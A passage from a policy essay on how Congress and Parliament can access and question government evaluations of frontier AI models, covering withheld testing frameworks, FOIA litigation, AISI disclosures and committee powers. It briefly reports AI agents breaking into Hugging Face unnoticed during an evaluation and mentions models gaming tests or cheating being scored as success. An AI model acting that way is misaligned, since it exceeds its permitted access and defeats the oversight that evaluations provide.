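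Congress could infer little about any particular model from CAISI's silence, because the instruction covered both reassuring and alarming assessments. An assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 still came out in July. A suspicious member might wonder whether officials were more willing to discuss the risks of Chinese models than those of American ones, but one report isn't enough to establish a pattern.

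### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

On 12 June, the date by which the House members wanted their briefing, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive on its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models. MeriTalk reports that the administration forced Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The company suspended both models worldwide. Officials had never before used this export-control power to restrict access to an AI model, according to the *Complaint* (2026) in a later lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit seeking the administration's rules.

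Officials first restored access to Mythos 5 for a small group of unnamed trusted partners, and on 30 June they lifted the controls on both models. In the meantime, the government had worked with Anthropic to strengthen security, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Transformer reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to reopen access. It names cabinet members and White House aides who influenced the episode, and mentions several business leaders, but no members of Congress.

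Members of Congress needed to know what the models could do on 12 June to judge whether the suspension was too harsh. To judge whether the reopening was too hasty, they also needed tests of the strengthened safeguards. CAISI seems to have tested the technology in question days before the suspension, but under the June instruction it could not publish its findings. Members could complain that the decision was abrupt and unpredictable, but they could not show that it was wrong.

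Accounts of the administration's dealings with OpenAI over GPT-5.6 differ on whether the company agreed to terms or went along with a request. According to Fortune (2026), five senators described a request that OpenAI limit the model to vetted partners. MeriTalk reports that they said the company limited access after discussions with the administration. Protect Democracy alleges that the two sides negotiated a private agreement. These accounts could describe the same events, but the difference affects the company's legal position, and Congress had no published document showing which had happened.

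OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was already public by then, so people could learn more about a nonprofit's tests of the model than about the government's.

### Rules that companies had read

On 3 August an unnamed White House official announced that the testing framework was complete, but would not disclose its contents. The official did not call the contents classified, but told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

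Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already submitted edits to a draft of the framework in late July, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune. The next day the White House went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for its most important technology.

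Curi obtained an outline from people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and "national security risks", but does not clearly define either term. Open models are exempt. During the government's review, developers would keep a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log everyone who did. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release.

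These details would matter to a committee. Vague definitions leave officials free to cover one company's model and exempt a rival's. The preference for nearly finished models makes the tests more relevant to the versions customers will use, but the tests could miss dangers from a developer's internal use of earlier versions. Curi also reports that officials from various parts of the administration would share the review, so Congress might have no single person to hold responsible. Members who wanted to raise these issues had to rely on anonymous sources instead of the text.

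Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly wrote to the administration on the day it announced the framework (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They asked it to provide, within 30 days, an unclassified explanation of its approach to limiting access to advanced models, "with a classified annex if necessary". According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), their questions included how officials would decide that a model was a national security risk and which agencies would make the decision.

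The senators' proposed format allowed officials to protect real secrets. CyberScoop reports that the senators thought the administration had been too passive when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and had overstepped when it suspended Anthropic's models. They warned that customers who feared sudden interruptions to American models might switch to Chinese ones, and they called for a framework set in law.

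The NSA's director had already briefed the two leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, including Warner, its senior Democrat, on Mythos. Warner still needed to ask how the administration made its decisions, because a senator cannot learn from a private briefing on what one model can do which models officials will restrict, or why.

Three days later a Republican senator, Jim Banks of Indiana, wrote to Bessent about the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins. He suggested that unreleased models might fall outside existing oversight and urged the administration to close any gaps (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). He wanted stronger security and protection against Chinese theft, so he was advising the administration more than challenging its secrecy. But his letter showed that concern about what companies were running in private was not limited to Democrats.

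Congress also started asking in August why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports, according to the Associated Press story that ABC News carried. The story does not name the members or mention an answer. The senators' 30-day deadline passed in early September. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It is unclear whether the senators received a private reply.

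### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy requested the rules from four agencies on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records unless an exemption applies. It sued the agencies on 1 September, arguing that ordinary delays would make the records useless because developers released new models every few weeks or months. Protect Democracy (2026) proposed a court order requiring the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and, by the end of the month, to produce the records with an index justifying anything they withheld.

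In its suit, Protect Democracy sought the framework's text, the terms of participation, the identities of the participants and the legal authority for the programme. It expressly did not seek the classified benchmarks or thresholds. A complete victory would therefore have shown members of Congress how officials were supposed to obtain and use test results, but would not have given them any of the results. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) lists a declaration from Josh Becker, a California state senator, among the supporting documents. At least one legislator evidently hoped that a private lawsuit would make the administration disclose more.

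On 30 October the government told Protect Democracy that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them, even in part. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the two sides had reached an agreement in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's index:

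| Withheld records | Pages | Dates in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security; another statute; privileged communications |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Privileged communications |
| 28 messages to AI labs naming trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security; another statute; confidential business information |

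The government has a reasonable case for withholding the messages. It says officials compiled the names of trusted partners from confidential customer lists. Also, an attacker with those names could work out which organisations lacked early access to the best defensive tools.

The refusal to release any of the framework is harder to defend. FOIA's national security exemption covers only properly classified information, but in August a White House official had referred to the framework as unclassified, and the administration had discussed it with a group of companies. Officials may have classified it later, or it may contain a few sensitive details, but neither would obviously justify withholding all seven pages. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November.

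The refusal revealed some useful facts. Until then, the public had only the White House's announcement and anonymous accounts of the framework's contents. The index gives the framework's title, date and length, which a committee can put in a request or subpoena. The first messages clearing trusted partners are dated more than a month before the framework, so officials were deciding who could get early access before they had finished the rules for it. The government pointed only to a draft of the executive order for legal authority. A member could reasonably ask whether any other document addressed the subject.

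A congressional committee could demand the same records before the court rules, or even if Protect Democracy loses. FOIA states that it does not authorize withholding information from Congress, so the administration could not rely on its exemptions alone to refuse, though it might resist on other grounds.

### Bringing the testers closer to the president

In October, while the government was preparing its refusal, it was also planning to move three senior officials from CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, to the White House, according to a Reuters summary carried by CNA. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the unit's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI. A senior Commerce official said that six months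 earlier, around April, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to co-manage the unit. If so, Cairncross had already been invited to help run CAISI when he told it to stop publishing.

The administration's reason deserves serious consideration because CAISI tested models in June but had little influence over the decision to suspend Anthropic's. If its leaders worked near the people making such decisions, they could correct misunderstandings before they became policy. Supporters of the change told the Associated Press that it might also bring the unit more prominence and money. Britain's AISI is an encouraging precedent, since its chief technology officer advises the prime minister and it still publishes detailed evaluations.

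The critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the White House will alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. They do not identify any finding that officials have altered. But findings had already been muted while CAISI still answered to the Commerce Department, so keeping it there was evidently not enough to protect its publications.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, thought the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that called for secrecy and executive discretion, and was overlooking consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Harms in those areas affect many people who could not attend a classified briefing but might recognise a problem if they could read the findings.

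The White House can benefit from closer contact with its testers without Congress learning anything more, and the results may become harder for Congress to get. The government claimed that the framework was exempt from disclosure partly because of privileges for presidential communications and internal deliberations. It could make the same argument about test reports that officials prepare for the president's advisers. A requirement to send each assessment to a committee would reduce this risk while keeping the benefits of closer contact. In November the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the unit. It pointed instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

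### What held Congress back

It is unclear whether any congressional committee saw the framework or CAISI's results in private. Protect Democracy alleged in its complaint that neither Congress nor the public had seen the rules, but it was seeking a quick ruling, so it had reason to put this strongly, and it might not have known about a classified briefing. If a committee did see the material, secrecy would have made it hard for members to use it to persuade their colleagues.

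The letters put bipartisan concern on record and gave officials specific questions to answer, but officials who ignored them faced no consequences. The House was closely divided, so the 19 Republicans who signed the May letter could have joined Democrats to form a majority and demand a reply. However, voting to compel their own party's administration to answer would have been far harder for them than signing a courteous letter.

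A hearing could at least have made officials explain themselves in public. The House's cybersecurity subcommittee held one on AI in June, the month CAISI stopped publishing, but all the witnesses came from companies and private groups, so members could not ask Cairncross about his instruction there. Members did not need the secret findings to invite officials.

Despite the secrecy, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November to make reviews compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer would have to let the NSA examine a covered model before releasing it, and disclose how it had trained the model and tested its safety. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take another 30. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's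 recommendations before deployment, but could deploy the model without them if the government missed the deadline.

The unpublished findings would have helped the two sponsors decide whether those terms were sensible. If CAISI usually needed six weeks to find a serious danger, for instance, a 30-day review with an extension would be about right, but one without an extension would miss many dangers. If it usually needed three months, companies could often deploy a model before the NSA knew enough to object. The sponsors also couldn't check from public information how many models officials had covered under the voluntary framework, or whether companies had followed the officials' advice.

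Other members of the House were working with the administration. In November, House Republicans introduced four bills that would give the Department of Homeland Security and its cyber agency more expertise and responsibility for AI threats. One would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI, with no power to regulate. Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, said the bills supported the administration's efforts, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Given that view, he has little reason to challenge the administration over seven unpublished pages. The four bills have the same 3 January deadline as the FRONTIER Act and H.R. 9363.

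The best evidence that Congress lacked will as well as information comes from a vote the administration needed, on renewing a 2015 statute that protects companies from liability when they share information. In July the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump had ordered, which relies on such sharing. The protection was due to expire on 30 September, and a senior official admitted at the launch that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

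Either chamber could use this leverage without a veto-proof majority by refusing to renew the protection. Congress could have asked to see GOLD EAGLE's terms and the testing framework first. The Senate voted in August to extend the protection until 11 December, while the House passed a rival spending bill without an extension. Protect Democracy's account of the two bills mentions no condition about disclosure. Members had reason to be cautious, because a lapse might discourage companies from reporting flaws that criminals could use against hospitals and banks. But they could see, without reading any secret evaluation, that the administration wanted something from them.

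Congress's lack of information was most damaging in June, when the administration suspended and then restored Anthropic's models. Even a determined majority would have needed the test results to judge those decisions well. In most of the other disputes, members knew enough to demand documents, summon Cairncross or attach a condition to a bill they expected to pass, but Democrats lacked a majority and too few Republicans wanted a confrontation.

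Democrats will take control of both chambers in January, and their committee chairs will then be able to subpoena the framework and CAISSI's assessments, though the administration could contest the subpoenas in court for months. Democrats will still lack the votes to override a veto. If they obtain the records and still fail to change policy, that will be much stronger evidence than the events of 2026 that the main obstacle was a lack of votes rather than a lack of information.

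## Who in a legislature may see findings and question evaluators

A legislator's access to a finding depends on whether they may see it, whether they can compel someone to produce it, and whether they can question the people who ran the tests. Only someone who has read the transcripts can explain where a score came from, but the need to question testers is easy to overlook because a minister or a company's head of policy can give the headline score.

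| Who is admitted | Can they compel production? | Can they question the testers? |
|---|---|---|
| Any British MP or peer, through a written question | No; the minister chooses the answer | No |
| A Commons select committee, usually 11 MPs | It can summon people in Britain, but cannot itself order ministers to attend or departments to hand over papers | Officials attend, but speak for ministers |
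| Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, nine MPs and peers | The intelligence agencies must provide information unless a minister vetoes it | Agency staff, yes; the law does not list AISI |
| A committee of Congress | Yes, if the chair or a majority wants to | Yes, although the executive may resist |
| Minority members of Congress | Only through a few weak procedures | If the testers agree to come |
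| The eight senior leaders of Congress | Not as a group | If officials bring them, and usually without staff to help |

### What ministers tell Parliament about AISI

Parliament has no special right to AISI's results. AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced that it aimed to publish "a select portion" of them, leaving out proprietary, sensitive and national security information (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent people from manipulating its tests. It also said it could not test every model. An MP who finds no report on a model therefore cannot tell whether AISI never tried to test it, tested it and kept the result private, or asked for access and did not get it.

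When the institute changed its name in February 2025, Kyle (2025), then the science secretary, wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee and promised to keep both Houses updated on the institute's work. He did not say how often, or whether the updates would include test results.

In May 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, called on the next government to name any developer that refused AISI pre-release access to its models, and to report the developer's reasons. In January 2026 an MP asked in a written question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. The AI minister refused to give "a running commentary on models being tested", citing commercial and security sensitivities (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial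 Intelligence*). Asked in another question how adequate the government's risk modelling was, the minister answered in March by describing AISI's purpose (Narayan, 2026).

The government did not keep to a blanket refusal, which has the merit that nobody can infer anything from it. The House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister volunteering in June that AISI had both Mythos and Fable before release. In September, after newspapers reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, the Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey raised the matter with the prime minister, Andy Burnham. Burnham replied that members on all sides could join the government's discussion of AI, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. A government spokesperson added that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

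Perhaps the companies had agreed to these disclosures but would have refused in January. Still, if a government confirms access when the news is good and otherwise says the information is too sensitive to share, Parliament gets a flattering picture of how well voluntary testing works. A quarterly list of the developers that had granted or refused access would correct this.

### Two months to arrange a meeting

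In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee questioned three ministers, including Narayan, in what its chair, Liam Byrne, called the final panel of an inquiry into AI and work (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). That month it also asked to meet AISI itself. In a letter to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, dated 7 September, Byrne complained that the request had gone unconfirmed until that week (Byrne, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026). AISI had then proposed a date in the party conference recess, when members would be away. Byrne called the meeting "central" to the committee's evidence and asked for a reply by 15 September.

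*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a letter from De Zoete to Byrne about AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra and its lack of access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Byrne, a committee chair, therefore got an answer to the kind of question that ministers had refused to answer in January, though the press had already reported much of it. It is unclear whether the letter dealt with the meeting, or whether the meeting took place.

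The delay may have been due to poor scheduling rather than evasion, since AISI is a small organisation with many demands on its time. But another British body responded faster that summer. The Treasury Committee wrote to the National Cyber Security Centre about frontier models on 25 June (*Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre*, 2026), and the centre replied on 16 July (National Cyber Security Centre, 2026). The centre is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, so secrecy evidently doesn't prevent a prompt answer. Writing a letter is easier than arranging a meeting, but it doesn't let the committee ask follow-up questions on the spot.

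The science committee was also waiting for answers. In early September its chair, Dame Chi Onwurah, sent ministers questions about the Hugging Face break-in, pre-deployment evaluations and a possible conflict of interest at a research agency. McDonald (2026), the science minister, addressed the conflict of interest and said that the AI minister would answer the rest separately. Recent changes in Whitehall make it easier to split replies between ministers in this way. Narayan now has posts in the Cabinet Office and the business department, while AISI's website still places it in the old science department. Several committees can claim to oversee AISI, which gives Parliament more chances to ask questions, but no committee has an undisputed duty to follow up.

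### The Osmotherly Rules

AISI's staff are civil servants, so when they appear before a committee they are covered by government guidance known as the Osmotherly Rules. Under these rules, they give evidence on behalf of ministers and under their direction. Ministers choose which officials attend, although the 2014 edition says they should normally agree when a committee asks for someone by name. Officials may explain facts and the reasons for a policy, but they should not disclose their advice to ministers or say whether they personally think the policy is right.

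This arrangement makes sense for most of government but works less well for testers. Ministers answer to Parliament for what their departments do, and officials who publicly disagreed with them would soon lose their trust. The rules allow an official to report a fact, such as that a model finished a simulated attack in 3 attempts out of 10. But whether this makes the model too dangerous to release without new safeguards is partly a technical judgement and partly a policy one, so a cautious official will leave out the most useful part of the technical judgement.

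The government wrote these rules for its own staff, and Parliament has never formally endorsed them. Under an exception in the rules, officials who run major government projects can account to committees for how they carried out those projects, instead of speaking only for the minister. A similar exception would let AISI's director defend a test and say what the institute concluded from it, while leaving policy choices to ministers.

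In practice, committees often hear from the minister instead of the evaluators. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), the transcript of a February session, lists the minister, Narayan, as the only witness. He could explain the government's approach, but MPs could not ask him about a model's outputs in testing.

### Calling the companies

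In October, Byrne's committee questioned Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in public. LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* reports that the committee set the companies a deadline to confirm they would attend and asked for written answers beforehand. Among other things, it wanted to know whether they would accept compulsory testing and incident reports.

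OpenAI sent Tom Duff Gordon, its head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and Anthropic sent Lord Booth-Smith, who has the equivalent job there. Duff Gordon told MPs why OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra: "We found it didn't refuse enough", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. OpenAI had therefore disclosed a finding about an unreleased model to legislators in public. But MPs also needed to ask the person who ran the tests how often the model had refused, which requests it had accepted and what refusal rate would have been good enough.

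A select committee can ask for that person by name, and can formally summon anyone in Britain, but not anyone abroad. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg repeatedly declined to appear before a Commons committee investigating Facebook, and the committee could do little about it. Later that year the same committee obtained internal Facebook documents because an American software executive who had copies was visiting London. Parliament sent an officer to his hotel to warn him of the consequences if he did not hand them over.

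Frontier developers mostly test their models in the United States, and the American government can also affect what British testers see. Kelly cites a Politico report that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until American officials had reviewed them. The request reportedly came from the office of Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who had earlier told CAISI to stop publishing. No British committee can summon Cairncross. If AISI cannot test a model, it will have no findings of its own to share with Parliament, whatever British law requires it to disclose.

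### What the prime minister read out

The Liaison Committee, made up of select committee chairs, questions the prime minister a few times a year. On 30 November Burnham read to the committee from a letter AISI had sent him over the weekend. AISI believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. Burnham had asked AISI to publish the letter that afternoon, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

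*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) had a faster effect than any AISI evaluation that year. Burnham repeated its conclusion to the most senior backbenchers in the Commons within a day or so, and the letter was soon public. But he decided when to publish it, and a prime minister who found it inconvenient could have withheld it.

The MPs also lacked a result that Burnham had already received. AISI had given a version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra its most advanced cyber test, which the institute expected to remain useful for months. The model solved it in 5 hours and 18 minutes, using about $50 of tokens. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that AISI shared the result with Burnham before his Monday statement and published it on Tuesday. A chair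 who had seen it could have asked him why OpenAI had been selling the model for two weeks, and whether he was satisfied with the safeguards OpenAI had added before release. Sending the Liaison Committee the result that morning, even in confidence, would have improved the hearing.

### A committee that can read secrets

Some findings are too sensitive for an ordinary select committee. Britain has a separate committee for secret material, the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC). The prime minister nominates its members after consulting the leader of the opposition, and each House then appoints the members drawn from it. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the ISC oversees MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, plus some other parts of government by agreement with the prime minister. The agencies must give it the information it asks for unless a minister vetoes disclosure on limited grounds. It reports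 to Parliament, but the prime minister can require it to leave out material that would harm the agencies' work.

The Act does not mention AISI, so the ISC needs the government's agreement to oversee AISI's tests. The ISC can already ask the National Cyber Security Centre what it knows about a model that can hack, because the centre is part of GCHQ. The ISC has complained for years that ministers give security work to ordinary departments without extending the committee's remit to cover that work. AISI is a strong candidate for an extension because it works with the intelligence agencies and withholds results on national security grounds, and the committees that normally question it cannot receive those results.

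The Commons can also use a motion called a humble address to order the government to produce documents and have the secret ones sent to the ISC. It did so in 2026 for papers on Peter Mandelson's appointment as ambassador to Washington. In May the ISC's deputy chairman, Sir Jeremy Wright, complained that ministers were redacting or withholding papers for reasons the motion did not allow, according to Nation.Cymru's *Ministers accused of putting ‘obstacles’ in way of truth over Mandelson files* (2026). The minister responsible answered that the redactions followed precedent.

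MPs could use the same procedure for AISI's unpublished evaluations. It would need a majority, and so some support from the governing party, but it has an advantage over an ordinary request. Wright could point to the exact terms the government had accepted in February and say it was breaking them, which a committee cannot do if it has only a promise to publish "where possible".

### Subpoenas in Congress

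Congressional committees can compel officials and companies to provide documents and testimony. Most House committees let their chair issue a subpoena alone, while Senate committees more often require the senior minority member's consent or a vote. In either chamber, a committee can subpoena the engineer who ran a test, which is the strongest remedy when other witnesses know only the summary.

Officials are harder to compel than companies. If an official defies a subpoena, Congress can ask the Justice Department to prosecute, but the department answers to the president. Congress can also sue, but a lawsuit can take long enough for a frontier model to be replaced several times. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021, under a different president.

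A company cannot claim executive privilege for its own records, so if CAISI has told a developer what it found, a committee might get those results sooner from the developer than from the government. The company could object that its agreement with CAISI requires confidentiality, and it could not give classified material to people not authorized to see it. Members could still use the company's logs and its own tests to check much of what officials claimed.

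Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in is a test of this route. Axios reported the inquiry in September 2026 in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. Hawley, a Republican who chaired a Judiciary subcommittee, could hold a hearing and had a realistic chance of persuading colleagues to support a subpoena. That put him in a much better position than the House Democrats who had asked Anthropic for its logs. OpenAI and outside researchers had already published accounts of the break-in, so the inquiry would add most if it obtained the unpublished records and let senators question the staff who designed the evaluation and those who failed to notice what the agents were doing.

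Senators would learn little from it about what the executive knew unless they also demanded OpenAI's correspondence with officials. OpenAI's files, like the government's, show when the company told CAISI about the break-in and what CAISI advised. Those facts would show whether the voluntary arrangements worked.

### What a minority can do

Members outside the majority have a few procedures of their own, including a 1928 statute under which a federal agency "shall" provide information requested by any seven members of the House Oversight Committee or any five of the Senate's homeland security and governmental affairs committee. It is unsettled whether courts will enforce the statute. An appeals court allowed members to sue in 2020, but they dropped their case after the Supreme Court agreed to review that decision, and the Supreme Court then vacated it. None of the five senators who asked for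 the testing framework in August 2026 sat on the homeland security committee, so they couldn't have invoked the statute themselves.

House rules also entitle the minority to at least one day of hearings with witnesses it chooses. When Andy Ogles's subcommittee held its June hearing on AI without a government witness, Democrats could have demanded such a day and invited CAISI's director. Invited witnesses can decline, but their absence may attract press coverage.

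Any House member can introduce a resolution of inquiry, which asks the president or directs a department head to provide facts. The committee responsible must act on it within 14 legislative days, or its sponsor can try to force it onto the floor. The process can put reluctant members on record, but the majority can vote the resolution down or suspend the deadline, as it did for part of 2025.

A single senator can press an agency to release a document by placing a hold on a nomination, which delays it. In April 2025 Ron Wyden, a Democrat in the minority, blocked the nominee to lead CISA, the agency responsible for cyber defence, to make it release a 2022 report on weak security in American phone networks. That July the agency promised to release it. A hold like this can help a senator obtain a specific document they already know about, but it doesn't help them discover which evaluations exist.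 It can also leave the agency without a permanent head.

### Who gets the secret briefing

By law, the president must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities. Together, the committees have around 45 members. For the most sensitive covert operations, the president can limit notice to the "Gang of Eight": the two parties' leaders in each chamber and the top member of each party on each intelligence committee. Administrations sometimes share other secrets with only this group. It always has four Democrats and four Republicans, whatever the election results.

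Members of Congress can see secrets relevant to their work without a security clearance because they were elected, but their staff need clearances. Few aides in House members' own offices can see the most restricted intelligence, and staff usually cannot attend briefings for the eight congressional leaders. In these settings, members therefore hear technical findings from the officials who produced the summary, without an aide who might have asked whether the test included active defenders.

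Which committees hear the results depends largely on which agency runs the tests. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so the Senate Commerce Committee and the House science and commerce committees oversee it, usually in public. The National Security Agency (NSA) answers mainly to the intelligence and armed services committees. Trump's June order and the bill by Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler both give the NSA a leading role, and Gottheimer sits on the House Intelligence Committee.

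The NSA may well be better at judging a model's hacking abilities, and the committees that oversee it are used to handling secrets. But a model that helps attackers break into banks or hospitals also concerns the committees that write laws for those institutions. If Congress assigns the tests to the NSA, it can still require an unclassified version of the findings for the committees that oversee the Commerce Department. Without that requirement, choosing the most technically qualified tester would also exclude most of Congress from the discussion.

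These jurisdictions will stay the same after the November elections, but from January Democrats will chair the committees in both chambers and decide on hearings and subpoenas. Republicans will have to rely on the minority's procedures. House subpoenas lapse with the Congress that issued them, so new chairs will have to issue their own. Hawley will lose his subcommittee chairmanship, though his inquiry could continue if a Democrat takes it over. The obvious candidate is Richard Blumenthal, who co-sponsored Hawley's bill on compulsory testing and is the senior Democrat on the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. That subcommittee's chair can issue subpoenas without the other party's consent.

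### A few cleared members or many

The usual argument for a small group is that fewer people can leak. Its members can build up knowledge over years and ask better questions than 435 representatives at a single briefing. Officials may also tell them things they would not tell a larger audience.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's experience with the CIA's interrogation programme shows the risk of relying on such briefings. The CIA at first told only the committee's two leaders about its interrogation methods. It briefed the full committee in September 2006, hours before President Bush revealed the programme to the public. The few members it had briefed before then had no independent way to check what it told them. Committee staff later read more than six million pages of CIA records and concluded that the agency had repeatedly given Congress inaccurate information. The committee, itself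 a small cleared group, could expose the problem only once it had its own staff and the original records.

Those staff did not interview the CIA officers involved, because a criminal investigation was under way. Defenders of the agency have used this to attack the report ever since. A committee examining an AI evaluation should insist on both documents and questioning, because each makes up for the other's weaknesses. For instance, the transcripts might show a model crashing a server, and the tester could explain why the grader had counted it as a success.

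Small groups are also easier to capture. A dozen legislators who depend on the same officials for all their information may come to see the subject as those officials do, and may fear losing access if they complain. Companies can have a similar influence, since people move between them and public life. Matt Clifford, who chaired a British research funding agency, agreed in 2026 to join Anthropic. He and the government first planned to manage the conflict by having him withdraw from some decisions, but he then resigned. Lord Booth-Smith, who spoke for Anthropic in October, is a life peer. Neither man did anything improper by taking the job, but anyone choosing members for a cleared AI group should ask about job offers as well as shareholdings.

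The most serious weakness of briefing only a small group of members is that the group cannot pass a law by itself. Giving every member all the findings would solve this, but the risk would be unacceptable for a few findings, such as a working method for attacking a power grid. Most of what members need to vote is much less sensitive, and all of them could have it: which models the government tested, when, with which safeguards, what the testers concluded and how confident they were. A committee with cleared staff could read the full reports, question the testers and tell other members whether the shorter version they received was fair. Its members should come from both parties, and the legislature rather than the executive should choose them. The nomination process for the UK's Intelligence and Security Committee doesn't quite give Parliament that choice.

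*Guardrails for Growth*, a report by Byrne's committee, recommends that AISI supply technical evidence, ministers decide which risks are acceptable and a separate regulator enforce the rules. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants companies, the public and Parliament to know who sets the limits, on what evidence and "with what right of challenge". They could make little use of that right without understanding the evidence.

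### Technical staff of their own

Caputo argues that courts and legislatures have often dealt with complex expert decisions by checking the procedure rather than the substance. A committee without technical staff will tend to do the same with evaluations. It can confirm that a test was run and that somebody signed the report, but not whether the test was any good.

Congress once had its own agency for assessing technology, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), created in 1972 under a board with equal numbers of members from each party and each chamber. OTA produced around 750 studies. Its work on President Reagan's plan for a missile shield is the closest precedent for AI evaluations, because the executive was enthusiastic about the technology and much of the evidence was secret. OTA's analysts had access to classified material, and in a 1988 unclassified report they warned of a significant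 chance that the system's software would fail catastrophically the first time it was needed in war. Every member of Congress could read and quote the report, although a dispute with the Pentagon over classification kept some chapters out.

A new Republican majority ended OTA's funding in 1995, when the office cost about $22 million a year. Critics considered it slow and duplicative, and some thought it leaned left. Its slowness would matter more today, because a major study could take two years, while AISI's results for one model changed noticeably with a later checkpoint. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA and could revive the office by funding it, but a new office would need to produce short assessments within weeks.

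The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, took over some of this work and set up a science and technology team in 2019. It has a legal right to agencies' records and can sue for them. It also gives requests from a committee's senior minority member the same priority as those from the chair, so Democrats could have asked it to examine CAISI's work in 2026 without any Republican votes. But the president can block a GAO lawsuit over records of foreign intelligence activities, and the executive can block a lawsuit over some privileged internal communications, a category it has already invoked for the testing framework. If the NSA or the White House takes on more of the testing, GAO may find it harder to examine.

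Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) is much smaller. It reads the research, interviews experts and writes short, impartial briefings for MPs and peers. A briefing can explain what a 50% time horizon is, which would improve many debates. POST has no right to see government records and doesn't test models. Select committees can appoint specialist advisers for an inquiry, so an MP preparing to question AISI could have an experienced evaluator draft the questions.

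A legislature that ran its own tests could check what an ordinary customer can do with a model and repeat published tests, but it could not replace AISI or CAISI. Its team would normally get only the public version of a model, with its safeguards on. Running the model may cost little, as AISI's hardest cyber test, which cost $50 to run, suggests. Most of the expense lies in designing a test and employing people who can interpret the results.

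A legislature would do better to start by hiring a few people who can read an evaluation critically. They could ask for the failed runs, notice that a score depended on how the tester treated cheating, and tell a committee chair which engineer to call as a witness. Congress already borrows scientists through fellowships, but outside foundations pay for some of these, and a few of those foundations have strong views on AI. Permanent staff paid by the legislature would cost more, but both parties could trust them more easily.

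## What may be kept secret, and from whom

Even an expert reader can do little with an evaluation if somebody has removed the pages that matter. Officials and developers usually give one of five reasons for withholding a finding:

- It would help someone cause harm.
- It would reveal state secrets.
- It would reveal trade secrets.
- It would let developers or models game the test.
- It would expose internal advice or embarrass the government.

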